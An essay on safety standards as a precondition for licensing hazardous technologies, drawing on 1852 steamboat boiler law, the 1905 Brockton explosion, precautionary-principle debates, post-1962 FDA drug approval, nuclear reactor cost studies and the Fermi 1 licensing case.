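# Safety standards as a precondition for licensing hazardous technologies

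## Licences, standards and the order in which they come

Licensing is one way a state controls dangerous technology. A public authority bans an activity, then lifts the ban for applicants who satisfy it that they can carry out the activity safely enough. Many countries license nuclear reactors, explosives factories and new pesticides in this way, and lawmakers now debate whether to do the same for the most capable AI models. To decide an application, the authority needs a safety standard, a stated criterion for judging whether something is safe enough. The technology sometimes comes before the standard. Engineers learn much of what they know about how a machine fails by running it, and some technologies had no safety standard until decades after the first deaths.

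### Permission before the fact

Safety law distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which ordinary speech uses interchangeably. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Risk is the likelihood that the harm will happen, usually considered together with its severity and the number of people it would affect. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of water spilt on the floor of a room, where a barrier across the entrance leaves the hazard in place but removes most of the risk. Steam under pressure is a hazard in any boiler, but the risk depends on the thickness of the plate, the state of the safety valve and the distance to the nearest worker. As a rough guide, the hazard determines which activities need permission, and whether a particular applicant gets it depends on the risk.

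A licence is permission from a public authority without which an activity is unlawful. *Permissioning and licensing*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists making and storing explosives and stripping asbestos among the kinds of work that need one. Licences are one of several controls under which work may start or continue only once the regulator has agreed. The regulator can also agree by granting a consent or by accepting a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

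The licence changes two things for the applicant. One is the default: if the authority does nothing, the activity stays unlawful, so delay falls on the person who wants to go ahead. The other is the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence and to lose if it falls short. When nobody can tell whether a plant is safe, an applicant for a licence fails. (The precautionary principle, which would have regulators act before the proof of harm is complete, leans the same way.)

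Unlike licensing, liability, routine inspection and fines treat the activity as lawful by default, and somebody other than the operator has to show that something went wrong, such as an injured passenger in court or an official who finds a breach. American steamboats went through both arrangements within fifteen years. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts that a federal law of 1838 made boat owners clearly liable for damages and treated an explosion in itself as evidence of negligence, unless the owner could rebut it. This strong form of liability produced very few lawsuits, partly because of attitudes to going to court and partly because the typical owner had too little money to be worth suing. Liability has this second weakness wherever an accident can cost more than the firm that caused it is worth.

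In the Steamboat Act of 1852, the U.S. Congress shifted the burden of proof to before the voyage. Customs collectors could not license a passenger steamer until they had "satisfactory evidence" that the owner had complied with the law. Inspectors had to examine the boilers before first use and once a year afterwards. The act also removed the presumption of negligence, as owners had urged.

### One requirement in three forms

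The boiler clauses of the 1852 Act also illustrate the different kinds of standard, because Congress wrote one requirement, that the boiler must not burst, in three ways.

A prescriptive standard says what must be built or done. In the Act, a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of inspected iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors rated every other high-pressure boiler by its strength relative to that one. The textbook formula for a thin cylinder shows what the rule amounts to. The stress in the plate is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness:

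σ = pD / 2t = (110 × 42) / (2 × 0.25) = 9,240 pounds per square inch

A boiler twice as wide needs plate twice as thick to hold steam at the same pressure. An inspector can check most of these dimensions with a ruler.

A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. Congress required inspectors to fill the boiler with water and pump up the pressure. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure had to be one and a half times the working pressure (a ratio of 165 to 110). This clause did not specify how the maker should build the boiler to withstand the test.

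A goal-based standard states a broad aim and requires the operator to show how it is met. The 1852 Act had such an aim, but it required the inspector to satisfy himself that the boiler could serve on the proposed route "without peril to life". A modern goal-based rule would keep the aim and require the owner to show how the boiler meets it.

Each form of standard has a different weakness. The plate rule is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it was written for riveted iron cylinders and offers little guidance on other shapes or metals. The water test works for any design, provided that it reproduces the way the boiler actually fails. The goal covers every danger, including unforeseen ones, but two competent inspectors can apply it to the same boiler and disagree. Congress seems to have recognised some of this, since it combined all three and left room for discretion. For boilers already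 in service, inspectors could depart from the pressure rules where applying them would be manifestly unjust, so long as they could do so safely. This was a mild case of grandfathering, the exemption of what already exists from a rule that binds newcomers.

### Three orders of events

A standard and the technology it governs can come in three orders.

Where the standard comes before operation, the authority publishes its criterion and applicants build to it. South Carolina's Boiler Safety Act of 2005, printed in the *Bulletin* of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors (2005), takes this approach to ordinary boilers. The Act requires makers of new boilers to follow the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) or another nationally recognised code.

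An authority that sets the standard case by case has no published rule that fits, so it works out the conditions for a single plant and writes them into that plant's licence. South Carolina does this for boilers of special design. The proponent must show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that the design is as safe as one that follows the regulations, and the permit then lists the conditions the owner must maintain. This test relies on an existing code for comparison, so an authority facing a technology with no code would need another basis for judging safety.

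In the remaining order the standard follows operation. People run the technology, accidents accumulate, and the rule comes out of the accidents.

A safety standard can come after a technology's first machines but before later ones. When Congress wrote the 1852 steamboat rules, people had been dying in steamboat accidents since at least 1816, but the rules were in place before any later passenger steamer began operating. Most safety codes follow this pattern, and the argument over licensing is mostly about the first machines of a kind.

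### Steam boilers, where the rules came last

Steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848, according to an estimate that Langlois and colleagues take from the historian Louis Hunter. Congress responded to individual disasters. After the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, a House committee reported a bill, but it soon failed. After the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its team experimented from 1831 to 1836, blew up test boilers in a quarry, and disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. The Institute serialised the team's report in its journal, but only 500 separate copies were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

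The explosion of the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati in April 1838, and Congress passed the first federal inspection law that year. The law required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no criteria to apply. Inspectors depended for their income on a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boat they inspected, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. In the eight months before the 1852 Act, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

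The two laws form a rough natural experiment, which Langlois and colleagues analysed using figures for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Explosions per million person-miles had already fallen about tenfold, from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, before the 1852 rules could have had any effect. The 1838 law made no detectable difference to that trend, but the 1852 law did. In 1853 the rate was 0.0022, compared with 0.0095 predicted from the earlier trend. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a rate of 0.0022 compared with a predicted 0.0037.

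The evidence suggests that inspection works with a standard and is worthless without one, but it doesn't establish this, because Congress changed several things at once in 1852, including who paid the inspectors and who could serve as an engineer. A new pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked had also spread in the years just before. Langlois and colleagues, whose paper is a first draft, give particular credit to the water tests, and they suspect that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation. According to their account, western builders had settled by the end of the 1830s on a cylindrical boiler of quarter-inch wrought iron, typically 42 inches in diameter. The numbers in the Act probably came from this design, which Congress used as its reference when it added a pressure limit and a test.

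None of this applied to factory boilers. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to insurers' records reprinted the following March in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and woodworking shops had the most explosions. *Steam*, an engineering handbook of the period, lists 198 explosions for 1887 and puts the ten-year average at about the same number.

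The explosion that changed the law happened at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shortly before 8 a.m. on 20 March 1905. About 400 people were at work, half of them in the part of the building that collapsed, and fire broke out within minutes. Fifty-eight people died. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) reports 117 injured, while the National Board gives 150.

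An inspector had examined this boiler on 28 December and declared it perfectly safe. Massachusetts already required a fusible plug, made of soft metal that melts and lets the steam out when the water runs low, and searchers found the plug unmelted in the wreckage. The cause appears to have been a crack in a lap joint, where the edge of one plate overlaps the next under a double row of rivets. Such a crack starts on the hidden face between the plates and can run deep along the seam before it shows. The company that had insured and inspected the boiler had a motive for calling the crack undetectable, as it did in its magazine, *The Locomotive*, but two state inspectors told the inquest the same thing. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said the moral responsibility lay with "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

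The steamboat rules of 1852 did not apply on land, and they might not have helped if they had. The Grover boiler was 72 inches across with three-eighths-inch plate, so the 1852 proportions would have rated it at about 96 pounds, and the 150-pound water test it passed when new would have justified 100. Both figures hold only for sound plate. The people who wrote the existing rules had learned from boilers that ran dry or were too weak from the start, but this one failed in another way. That danger was already known in the trade. In December 1897 American Machinist described a boiler that burst at a joint, from a crack that no inspection "save cutting the boiler to pieces" could have found.

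A second Massachusetts factory boiler exploded at Lynn in December 1906, and the governor spoke about boiler safety in his address the next month (Austin, *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906*, 2012). Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference" (J. F. Ahern, *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel*, 2015), but in 1907 the legislature passed an act on the operation and inspection of boilers. A five-man Board of Boiler Rules published three pages of rules in 1908, the date given in ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. ASME set up its own committee in 1911 to write a code that every state could use, and published it in 1915 as a single 114-page book, which has since grown to 28 books.

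Some of the delay was due to political opposition rather than learning. The ASME code had been available for ninety years when South Carolina passed a boiler law in May 2005. Over the last thirty of those years, legislators had introduced twenty boiler bills, and only the last became law, weeks after an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator named Tommy Jarvis. Businesses that used pressure equipment had opposed the earlier bills. A state that allows a technology into use before setting a standard has to write that standard against the wishes of people who already own the machines.

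One question the history of boilers raises for any technology that needs a licence is how much of the standard must exist before licensing begins. In 1838 Congress required boiler inspections but set no criteria for them, which was too little. A complete code would have had to cover lap-joint cracks, which nobody could have described before boilers with lap joints had aged and burst.

Different bodies have written boiler standards, including Congress in 1852, a state board in 1908 and a private society of engineers in 1915. Massachusetts law now lets the board either write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization" (Massachusetts Legislature, *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules*, 2021). For power boilers, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts has adopted the 2019 ASME code by reference. The rules are therefore drafted by people who understand boilers, some of whom make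 their living by selling them.

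## The case for requiring proof of safety first, and what waiting costs

Lawmakers who require proof of safety before a technology can be licensed often appeal to the precautionary principle. Germany adopted a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in its environmental policy in the mid-1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites a count of at least fourteen international documents that contain some version of the idea. These versions differ greatly in what they require.

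Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is the usual example of the weak form of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a government may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. Principle 15 doesn't settle who must prove what before a plant may open.

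The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, in Racine, Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It does not mention cost, and it says the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". Sunstein points out that everything depends on what the proponent has to prove, which the statement leaves open.

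Sunstein, an American law professor, describes four versions of the precautionary principle, which he takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Under the mildest, regulators may act even when harm is uncertain. Under the second, they add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm. Under the third, they require the best available technology. Under the strictest, they ban an activity until its promoter shows that it presents "no appreciable risk". A licensing requirement resembles the strictest version because it bans an activity until the applicant meets certain conditions, but a legislature can make those conditions easier to meet. The Steamboat Act of 1852, for instance, required only evidence of compliance with its boiler rules.

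### When a year's delay is worth its price

In 1974 economists published an argument for waiting that doesn't rely on a special dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that somebody wants to develop. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later. If the owner expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value because it keeps both options open in the meantime. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion by considering a ring road round Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average, then does the usual cost-benefit analysis, will commit to irreversible projects too often.

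Economists call the extra value of delaying an irreversible step quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by waiting. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and the decision-maker might learn more by waiting. The same argument for delay appears in calls to pause AI development.

Suppose that a plant yields 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years. With probability p the design has a hidden fault, and the fault causes one accident that costs 1,000. Operating now is worth, on average,

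10 − 1,000p

Waiting a year gives up 1 unit. If a perfect test at the end of that year exposes every faulty plant, only sound plants open, and waiting is worth

9 × (1 − p)

Waiting is the better choice when 991p is greater than 1, or when p exceeds about 0.1%. At that level of risk, the plant would still easily pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Even at a risk of 0.5%, operating now has an average value of 5, so a planner who looked only at the average would open the plant, but waiting is worth almost 9. The information gained by waiting adds about 5 units of value, and the year's delay takes away 1.

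If the test catches only half of the faulty plants, the other half open and have their accident. Waiting is then worth

9 × (1 − p/2) − 1,000 × p/2

and the break-even risk doubles to about 0.2%. For a test that catches a share q of faulty plants, the break-even is 1/(991q). A test that catches one faulty plant in ten is never worth the year. Wherever the risk is high enough for such a test to beat operating now, it is also high enough that leaving the plant shut for good beats both.

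The value of a licence therefore depends on the quality of the test behind it. q was close to zero for the crack in the Brockton boiler's lap joint, so making the shoe factory wait a year for its boiler would have achieved almost nothing.

The same arithmetic limits how long to wait. Suppose that a second year of testing, at a loss of another unit, would catch half of the faults that the first year missed. The second year is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.4%, so at a risk of 0.3% the best choice is to test for one year.

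The example also assumes that knowledge grows while the plant stands idle. A ban on lap-joint boilers would have prevented explosions, but it would also have prevented people from learning about the cracks, which appeared only with age. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but that it can also fail where people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

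### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle as a truism, but a useful one against interest groups that demand certainty before anyone regulates them. He rejects the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Other critics say such a rule would be ruinously expensive. Sunstein objects that it gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too.

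Regulation can create risks by taking away a benefit, as when slow approval keeps a medicine from patients who need it, or by pushing people towards a dangerous substitute. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, the likely substitutes included known carcinogens. Expensive limits on arsenic in public water could close local water systems and send households to private wells with more arsenic in them. In each case, both regulating and not regulating carry possible risks, so a rule against possible risks would forbid both.

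Sunstein argues that people believe the precautionary principle guides them because they consider the risks on only one side of a decision. They feel losses more than gains of the same size and trust nature more than new technology. A vivid accident, even an improbable one, comes to mind more easily than the side effects of a rule.

This is a good argument against a principle that covers everything a government might do. It is weaker against a licensing law, which names one activity and puts the burden of proof on one party, so nobody has to work out which option counts as precaution. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, whom Sunstein cites, warns that shifting the burden to the proponent of an activity can lead to overregulation, but he supports the shift because the proponent is best able to produce the information. Even the Wingspread Statement requires decision-makers to examine the full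 range of alternatives, including no action, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts only one risk.

The worked example avoids the paralysis because it measures the harm from an accident and the harm from delay in the same unit. Licensing authorities rarely do this. When an authority judges whether a reactor is safe, it leaves out the harm from coal burned for power while the reactor awaits approval. Sunstein's objection holds to that extent, and how much it matters depends on how much harm the delay does.

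### Drug approval after 1962

Some of the best-known estimates of the harm caused by waiting come from studies of American drug law. Before 1962, a drug maker applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had at most 180 days to refuse the drug if the maker hadn't shown it to be safe. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year removed the time limit and kept a drug off the market until the FDA approved it. They also required proof that the drug worked, in addition to proof that it was safe, and put clinical trials under FDA regulation.

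Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that firms introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had marketed before) a year from 1951 to 1962, before the amendments, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, after them. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. Projected forward, the model gave 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the whole gap of about 25 to the law. New drug introductions also fell relative to Britain's. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

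Having fewer new drugs is a loss only if some of the missing ones would have been useful. Peltzman used prices and sales to estimate what buyers gained from new drugs and what they wasted on ineffective ones, and found that the amendments caused a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. He checked this against expert opinion, including the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. Even on a deliberately pessimistic reading of those evaluations, buyers wasted $17.3 million a year on that year's new drugs before the amendments and $3.4 million after. The benefits of new drugs fell by roughly the same proportion, so he concluded that the law had cut good and bad drugs alike.

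Some of this evidence is weak. The model rests on fifteen yearly observations, and introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. In the model, the market accounts for that drop. The medical association's evaluations can also support a more favorable view of the law. By Peltzman's classification, 8 of the 80 assessed drugs from 1960–62 were "not effective", compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70, though the numbers are too small to settle the matter.

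Two further limits matter more for licensing. First, Peltzman left out the effects on drug safety and measured losses in money. People probably die when a good drug arrives late, but he didn't count those deaths. Second, the old law already required proof of safety, and the FDA used it to keep thalidomide, which caused deformities in babies born to European mothers, off the American market. Peltzman therefore estimated the cost of requiring more proof within an existing system of premarket control, and his estimate is little help in judging the cost of having such a system at all.

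Later work has mostly supported him on cost. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulatory changes were a major factor in the higher costs and risks of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. *Peltzman Revisited* examined two more recent changes. After Congress renewed the fee programme for generic drugs in 2017 and lowered barriers to manufacture, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. This discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost. The accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had net benefits that the paper calls unprecedented.

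The vaccines are better evidence for quick tests than for no tests, because their makers still had to run large trials before the FDA authorised them. In the worked example, a perfect test that took one month instead of a year would be worth waiting for once p exceeded about 0.008%. If the year-long test catches every faulty plant but wrongly rejects one sound plant in ten, the break-even risk rises from 0.1% to 0.19%, almost as much as it would if the test missed half of the faults.

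### Old plants and new ones

In practice, an older plant usually keeps running while the new one waits, which the example has so far left out. If the older plant does 4 units of harm a year that the new one would avoid, each year of the new plant is worth 5 units instead of 1. Even with a perfect test, waiting is then worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.5%.

The existing alternative to a nuclear reactor is often a coal-fired plant. Coal smoke harms people and the climate in normal operation, while the harm people fear from a reactor would come mostly from a rare accident. Sunstein notes that China turned to nuclear energy partly to reduce greenhouse gases and other air pollution. A licensing system that examines only the new technology will tend to favour the old one. Grandfathering can build the same bias into law, as it did for chemicals already on sale when the rules were introduced.

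A legislature can correct much of this by holding old plants to a standard too, as the U.S. Congress did with steamboats in 1852. How serious the remaining bias is depends on what people would use instead of the delayed technology. In 2003, Sunstein thought it sensible to urge a move from both coal and nuclear power to solar, but doubted that this was feasible or affordable. Solar panels have become far cheaper since then, so delaying a reactor does not necessarily mean burning more coal.

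### What made reactors expensive

A licensing system can also keep a technology out without refusing any applications, if meeting the standard costs too much. Critics of nuclear regulation believe this happened to American reactors. The reactors' costs certainly rose, but it is much harder to say how much of the increase regulation caused.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. They used "overnight" cost, which excludes interest during construction. American costs had escalated rapidly, but many other countries had much milder increases and some had periods of decline, so they concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". If that is right, something specific to the United States drove up costs there, and regulation is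 an obvious candidate. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, a Breakthrough Institute article by one of the three, puts the turning point at the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Delays then increased sharply, and costs soared at the plants under construction, about a third of the American fleet.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected that paper's method and conclusion. Overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large part of the total cost of a project that can take ten years or more. They calculated that the French reactors cost €106 billion with interest, compared with €73 billion in the data behind the original paper. South Korea was the only country whose costs appeared to fall in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. Koomey and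 colleagues agreed that the Three Mile Island accident had raised costs, partly through new regulation, but pointed out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it.

They have the stronger argument about interest, especially since delay is one of the main ways regulation could add to cost. But the dispute can't settle regulation's share of the cost, because neither side measured it. Countries differ in reactor size and utility structure as well as in their rules.

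Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, broke the cost of a plant into its parts. They began with 107 American plants and found that the overnight cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

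They then compared 61 cost items for one type of plant, a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Direct costs are the concrete, steel, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. The result is consistent with an earlier Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimate, reported by the Institute for Progress, that the quantities of material in a plant generally grew by 25 to 50% between the early 1970s and 1980, too little to explain the rise in total cost.

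Regulation would probably raise indirect costs, but so would bad management. The government database that supplied the figures lists new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, rework, inspections and low morale as causes. Productivity on nuclear sites fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally, with a steep drop just after Three Mile Island. In a survey at six plants, though, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which has little to do with safety rules.

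Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated regulation's effect on cost for only one part of a nuclear plant, the containment building, which is the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so 30% is not regulation's share of the rise in reactor prices. The estimate also depends on how the researchers classified causes. They counted part of the slowdown that followed new documentation rules as research and development, along with the thicker steel of a later design that was partly intended to improve safety. Safety requirements therefore probably accounted for more than 30% of the increase in the building's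 cost, but nobody has measured how much more.

The timing of the rules seems to have been part of the problem. According to an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the worst cases were those in which builders had to redo work halfway through construction to meet new, higher standards. Completing the standards before construction started would have avoided that expense, but they would have lacked some useful rules that regulators wrote in response to accidents. One such accident, a 1975 fire that burned through a room full of cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, happened when many of the country's reactors were already running or under construction.

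## Whether the law requires a finished standard before a licence

The U.S. Congress first let private companies own nuclear reactors in 1954. It could not have finished the safety standards beforehand, because no company had yet run a power reactor. West Germany faced the same difficulty when it passed its nuclear law in 1959. Both legislatures wrote a broad criterion into the statute and left officials to work out what it required of each plant. Opponents of particular reactors argued in court that this was not enough. The leading case in each country concerned a fast breeder reactor cooled with liquid sodium, one of the least familiar designs of its day, and each country's highest court let the officials go ahead without a finished technical standard.

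### What "adequate protection" means

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the licensing authority may approve a reactor only if it finds that the plant will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The Act does not define the phrase. The regulations instead use the phrase "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public. Neither expression means certainty, and a 1980 law journal note, *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, reports that courts treat the two as interchangeable.

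Adequate protection is a goal-based standard. In law it amounts to a finding that officials make about a particular plant, now largely by checking it against published regulations. A plant that complies is presumed safe enough, and an opponent can rebut that presumption only by showing something special about that plant.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. It may consider cost only when it requires more safety than that. Two years later the same group complained that the NRC had not defined "adequate protection", and the court allowed the NRC to continue deciding case by case.

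### The Fermi reactor and its advisers

In the 1950s the licensing authority was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had a duty both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). Its first major licensing dispute concerned the Enrico Fermi plant, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984) recounts the dispute, drawing largely on AEC records.

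The Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium, wanted to build a fast breeder there that would produce 100 megawatts of electricity. A fast breeder lacks the water or other moderator that most reactors use to slow their neutrons, and its spare neutrons turn the common form of uranium into plutonium, which can serve as fuel. Liquid sodium cools the reactor very well, but it can burn or explode if it meets air or water.

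Much of what the designers knew came from EBR-I, an experimental breeder in Idaho that produced 1.7 megawatts. In some tests its chain reaction had sped up as the core grew hotter, which is dangerous because the reaction can run away, whereas one that slows with heat tends to correct itself. On 29 November 1955 scientists were investigating this behaviour when an operator misunderstood a signal and used a slow shutdown control instead of a fast one. The incident lasted about two seconds and melted part of the core. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

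The company applied for a construction permit in January 1956. On 6 June the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, reported that it knew of no facts or calculations showing the reactor to be unsafe, but that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that it could run at this site without danger to the public. The committee wanted proof that the instability seen at EBR-I could not occur in the new design, and evidence that the containment would hold if melted fuel ran together and restarted the chain reaction. A 15-megawatt breeder, EBR-II, might have provided some of this evidence, but the AEC did not expect to start it until 1959, too late to serve as a prototype.

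Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was one of its optimists and was confident that experiments would settle the known questions. But he worried about the lack of a prototype, because new technologies produce surprises, and many of these can be "matters of apparently trivial detail". He also thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide what probability of an accident it would accept, given the national importance of the project.

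The AEC's staff agreed that nobody could yet assure safe operation, but expected to have the answers by the time the plant was ready. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. One of the three, Harold Vance, said that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but that waiting might delay a very important programme. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The AEC did not publish the advisers' full report until October, although a senior official had given the company a copy in June.

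Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo demanded a hearing. They also had political motives, since they favoured publicly owned reactors and 1956 was an election year. At the hearing, which ran from January to August 1957, four members of the advisory committee stood by the June letter but noted that research had since advanced. The AEC upheld the permit in 1958 and 1959. In its final decision, it found reasonable assurance of safety only "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit".

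### Leaving the safety finding until later

The unions argued that the Act required the same safety finding before construction as before operation. In June 1960 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one, adding that the AEC needed compelling reasons to put a reactor near so many people. The dissenting judge, Warren Burger, replied that the AEC had to be free to proceed step by step in a field with so much scientific uncertainty.

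The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961). Justice Brennan, for the majority, held that the definitive finding of adequate protection could wait until the company applied for its operating licence. To permit construction, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. Brennan reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast, and that engineers might solve a seemingly insuperable problem during construction. Congress knew how the AEC issued permits and had not changed the practice. The company had accepted that it might never be allowed to operate the plant.

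Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He called the majority's reading of the Act a "light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process. He argued that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the agency would be inclined to license it, because no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that cannot be used.

Douglas's point does not depend on officials being weak or dishonest. Take the plant from the earlier example, which yields 10 units of benefit over its life and has an accident costing 1,000 if it contains a hidden fault, and suppose that it costs 8 units to build. Before construction, going ahead is worth

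10 − 8 − 1,000p

which is positive only if the probability of a fault, p, is below 0.2%. After construction the 8 units are gone whatever happens. Running the plant is then worth 10 − 1,000p, which is positive for any p below 1%. An honest official who weighs costs against benefits will therefore accept five times as much risk in a finished plant as in a planned one. The 1987 ruling on cost forbids the NRC to reason in this way about adequate protection, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the money already spent has influenced a judgment about what is adequate.

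American practice gives Douglas some support. In 1979 opponents of a plant in Indiana made the same argument to the appeals court in Washington. The court accepted that the argument might have force in some cases, but would not presume that officials would neglect their duty. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois an operating licence because it lacked confidence in the quality of the contractors' work. The board approved the plant later that year, after further inspections and hearings.

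There is still a good case for the Court's ruling. A reactor without fuel cannot release radiation, so the public runs no nuclear risk while the company builds and the researchers keep testing. If the first decision had to be final, the company could not start building until the research was done. The arrangement is safe as long as the second decision could really go against the company.

Fermi 1 achieved its first chain reaction in August 1963. By then, tests with a stiffer core at EBR-I had confirmed that the bowing rods caused the instability and that designers could prevent it, much as the AEC had hoped. The reactor later failed for a different reason. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a piece of zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The plate was part of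 a lining that the designers had added late to limit the effects of a meltdown. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped.

This was the kind of surprise that Brooks had described. The accident is weak evidence that the AEC should have finished a standard first, because a standard for fast breeders written in 1956 would have covered temperature effects and containment, but probably not a loose lining. The accident better supports the committee members who wanted to test the design at a remote site, where a surprise would have put fewer people at risk.

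### Criteria drawn from plants already approved

The AEC judged Fermi 1 and the reactors that followed it without published design rules. An applicant described the site, the plant and the accidents it thought possible, and the staff and the advisory committee asked questions until they were satisfied. They paid particular attention to whether the containment would hold the "maximum credible accident", the worst they considered believable. From 1962 the AEC had published criteria for choosing sites, but reviewers still judged designs by principles they had developed from one application to the next.

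A panel that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had appointed to streamline licensing recommended writing down the principles that the AEC's staff already used. The commissioners approved draft criteria on 10 November 1965 and released them for comment twelve days later. Twenty-two organisations and individuals commented, and most wanted the draft clearer or better organised. The AEC's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967) describes the 1965 criteria as largely the staff's existing principles, and presents a revised set of 70 intended to guide applicants without adding requirements.

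NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* contains the staff's account of the changes made for the final version. The staff gave way to industry on some points. Reactor makers had wanted to delete a criterion on brittle fracture, the sudden cracking of steel that is too cold to stretch, but agreed to keep it after the staff removed its specific temperature margins. The staff also dropped a requirement for two independent emergency cooling systems and accepted one with enough spare capacity. They were firmer on industry codes. Commenters said that a plant built to an applicable code should not have to show that the code was good enough. The staff replied that nuclear codes were not yet developed enough to assume this, and still required applicants to evaluate them.

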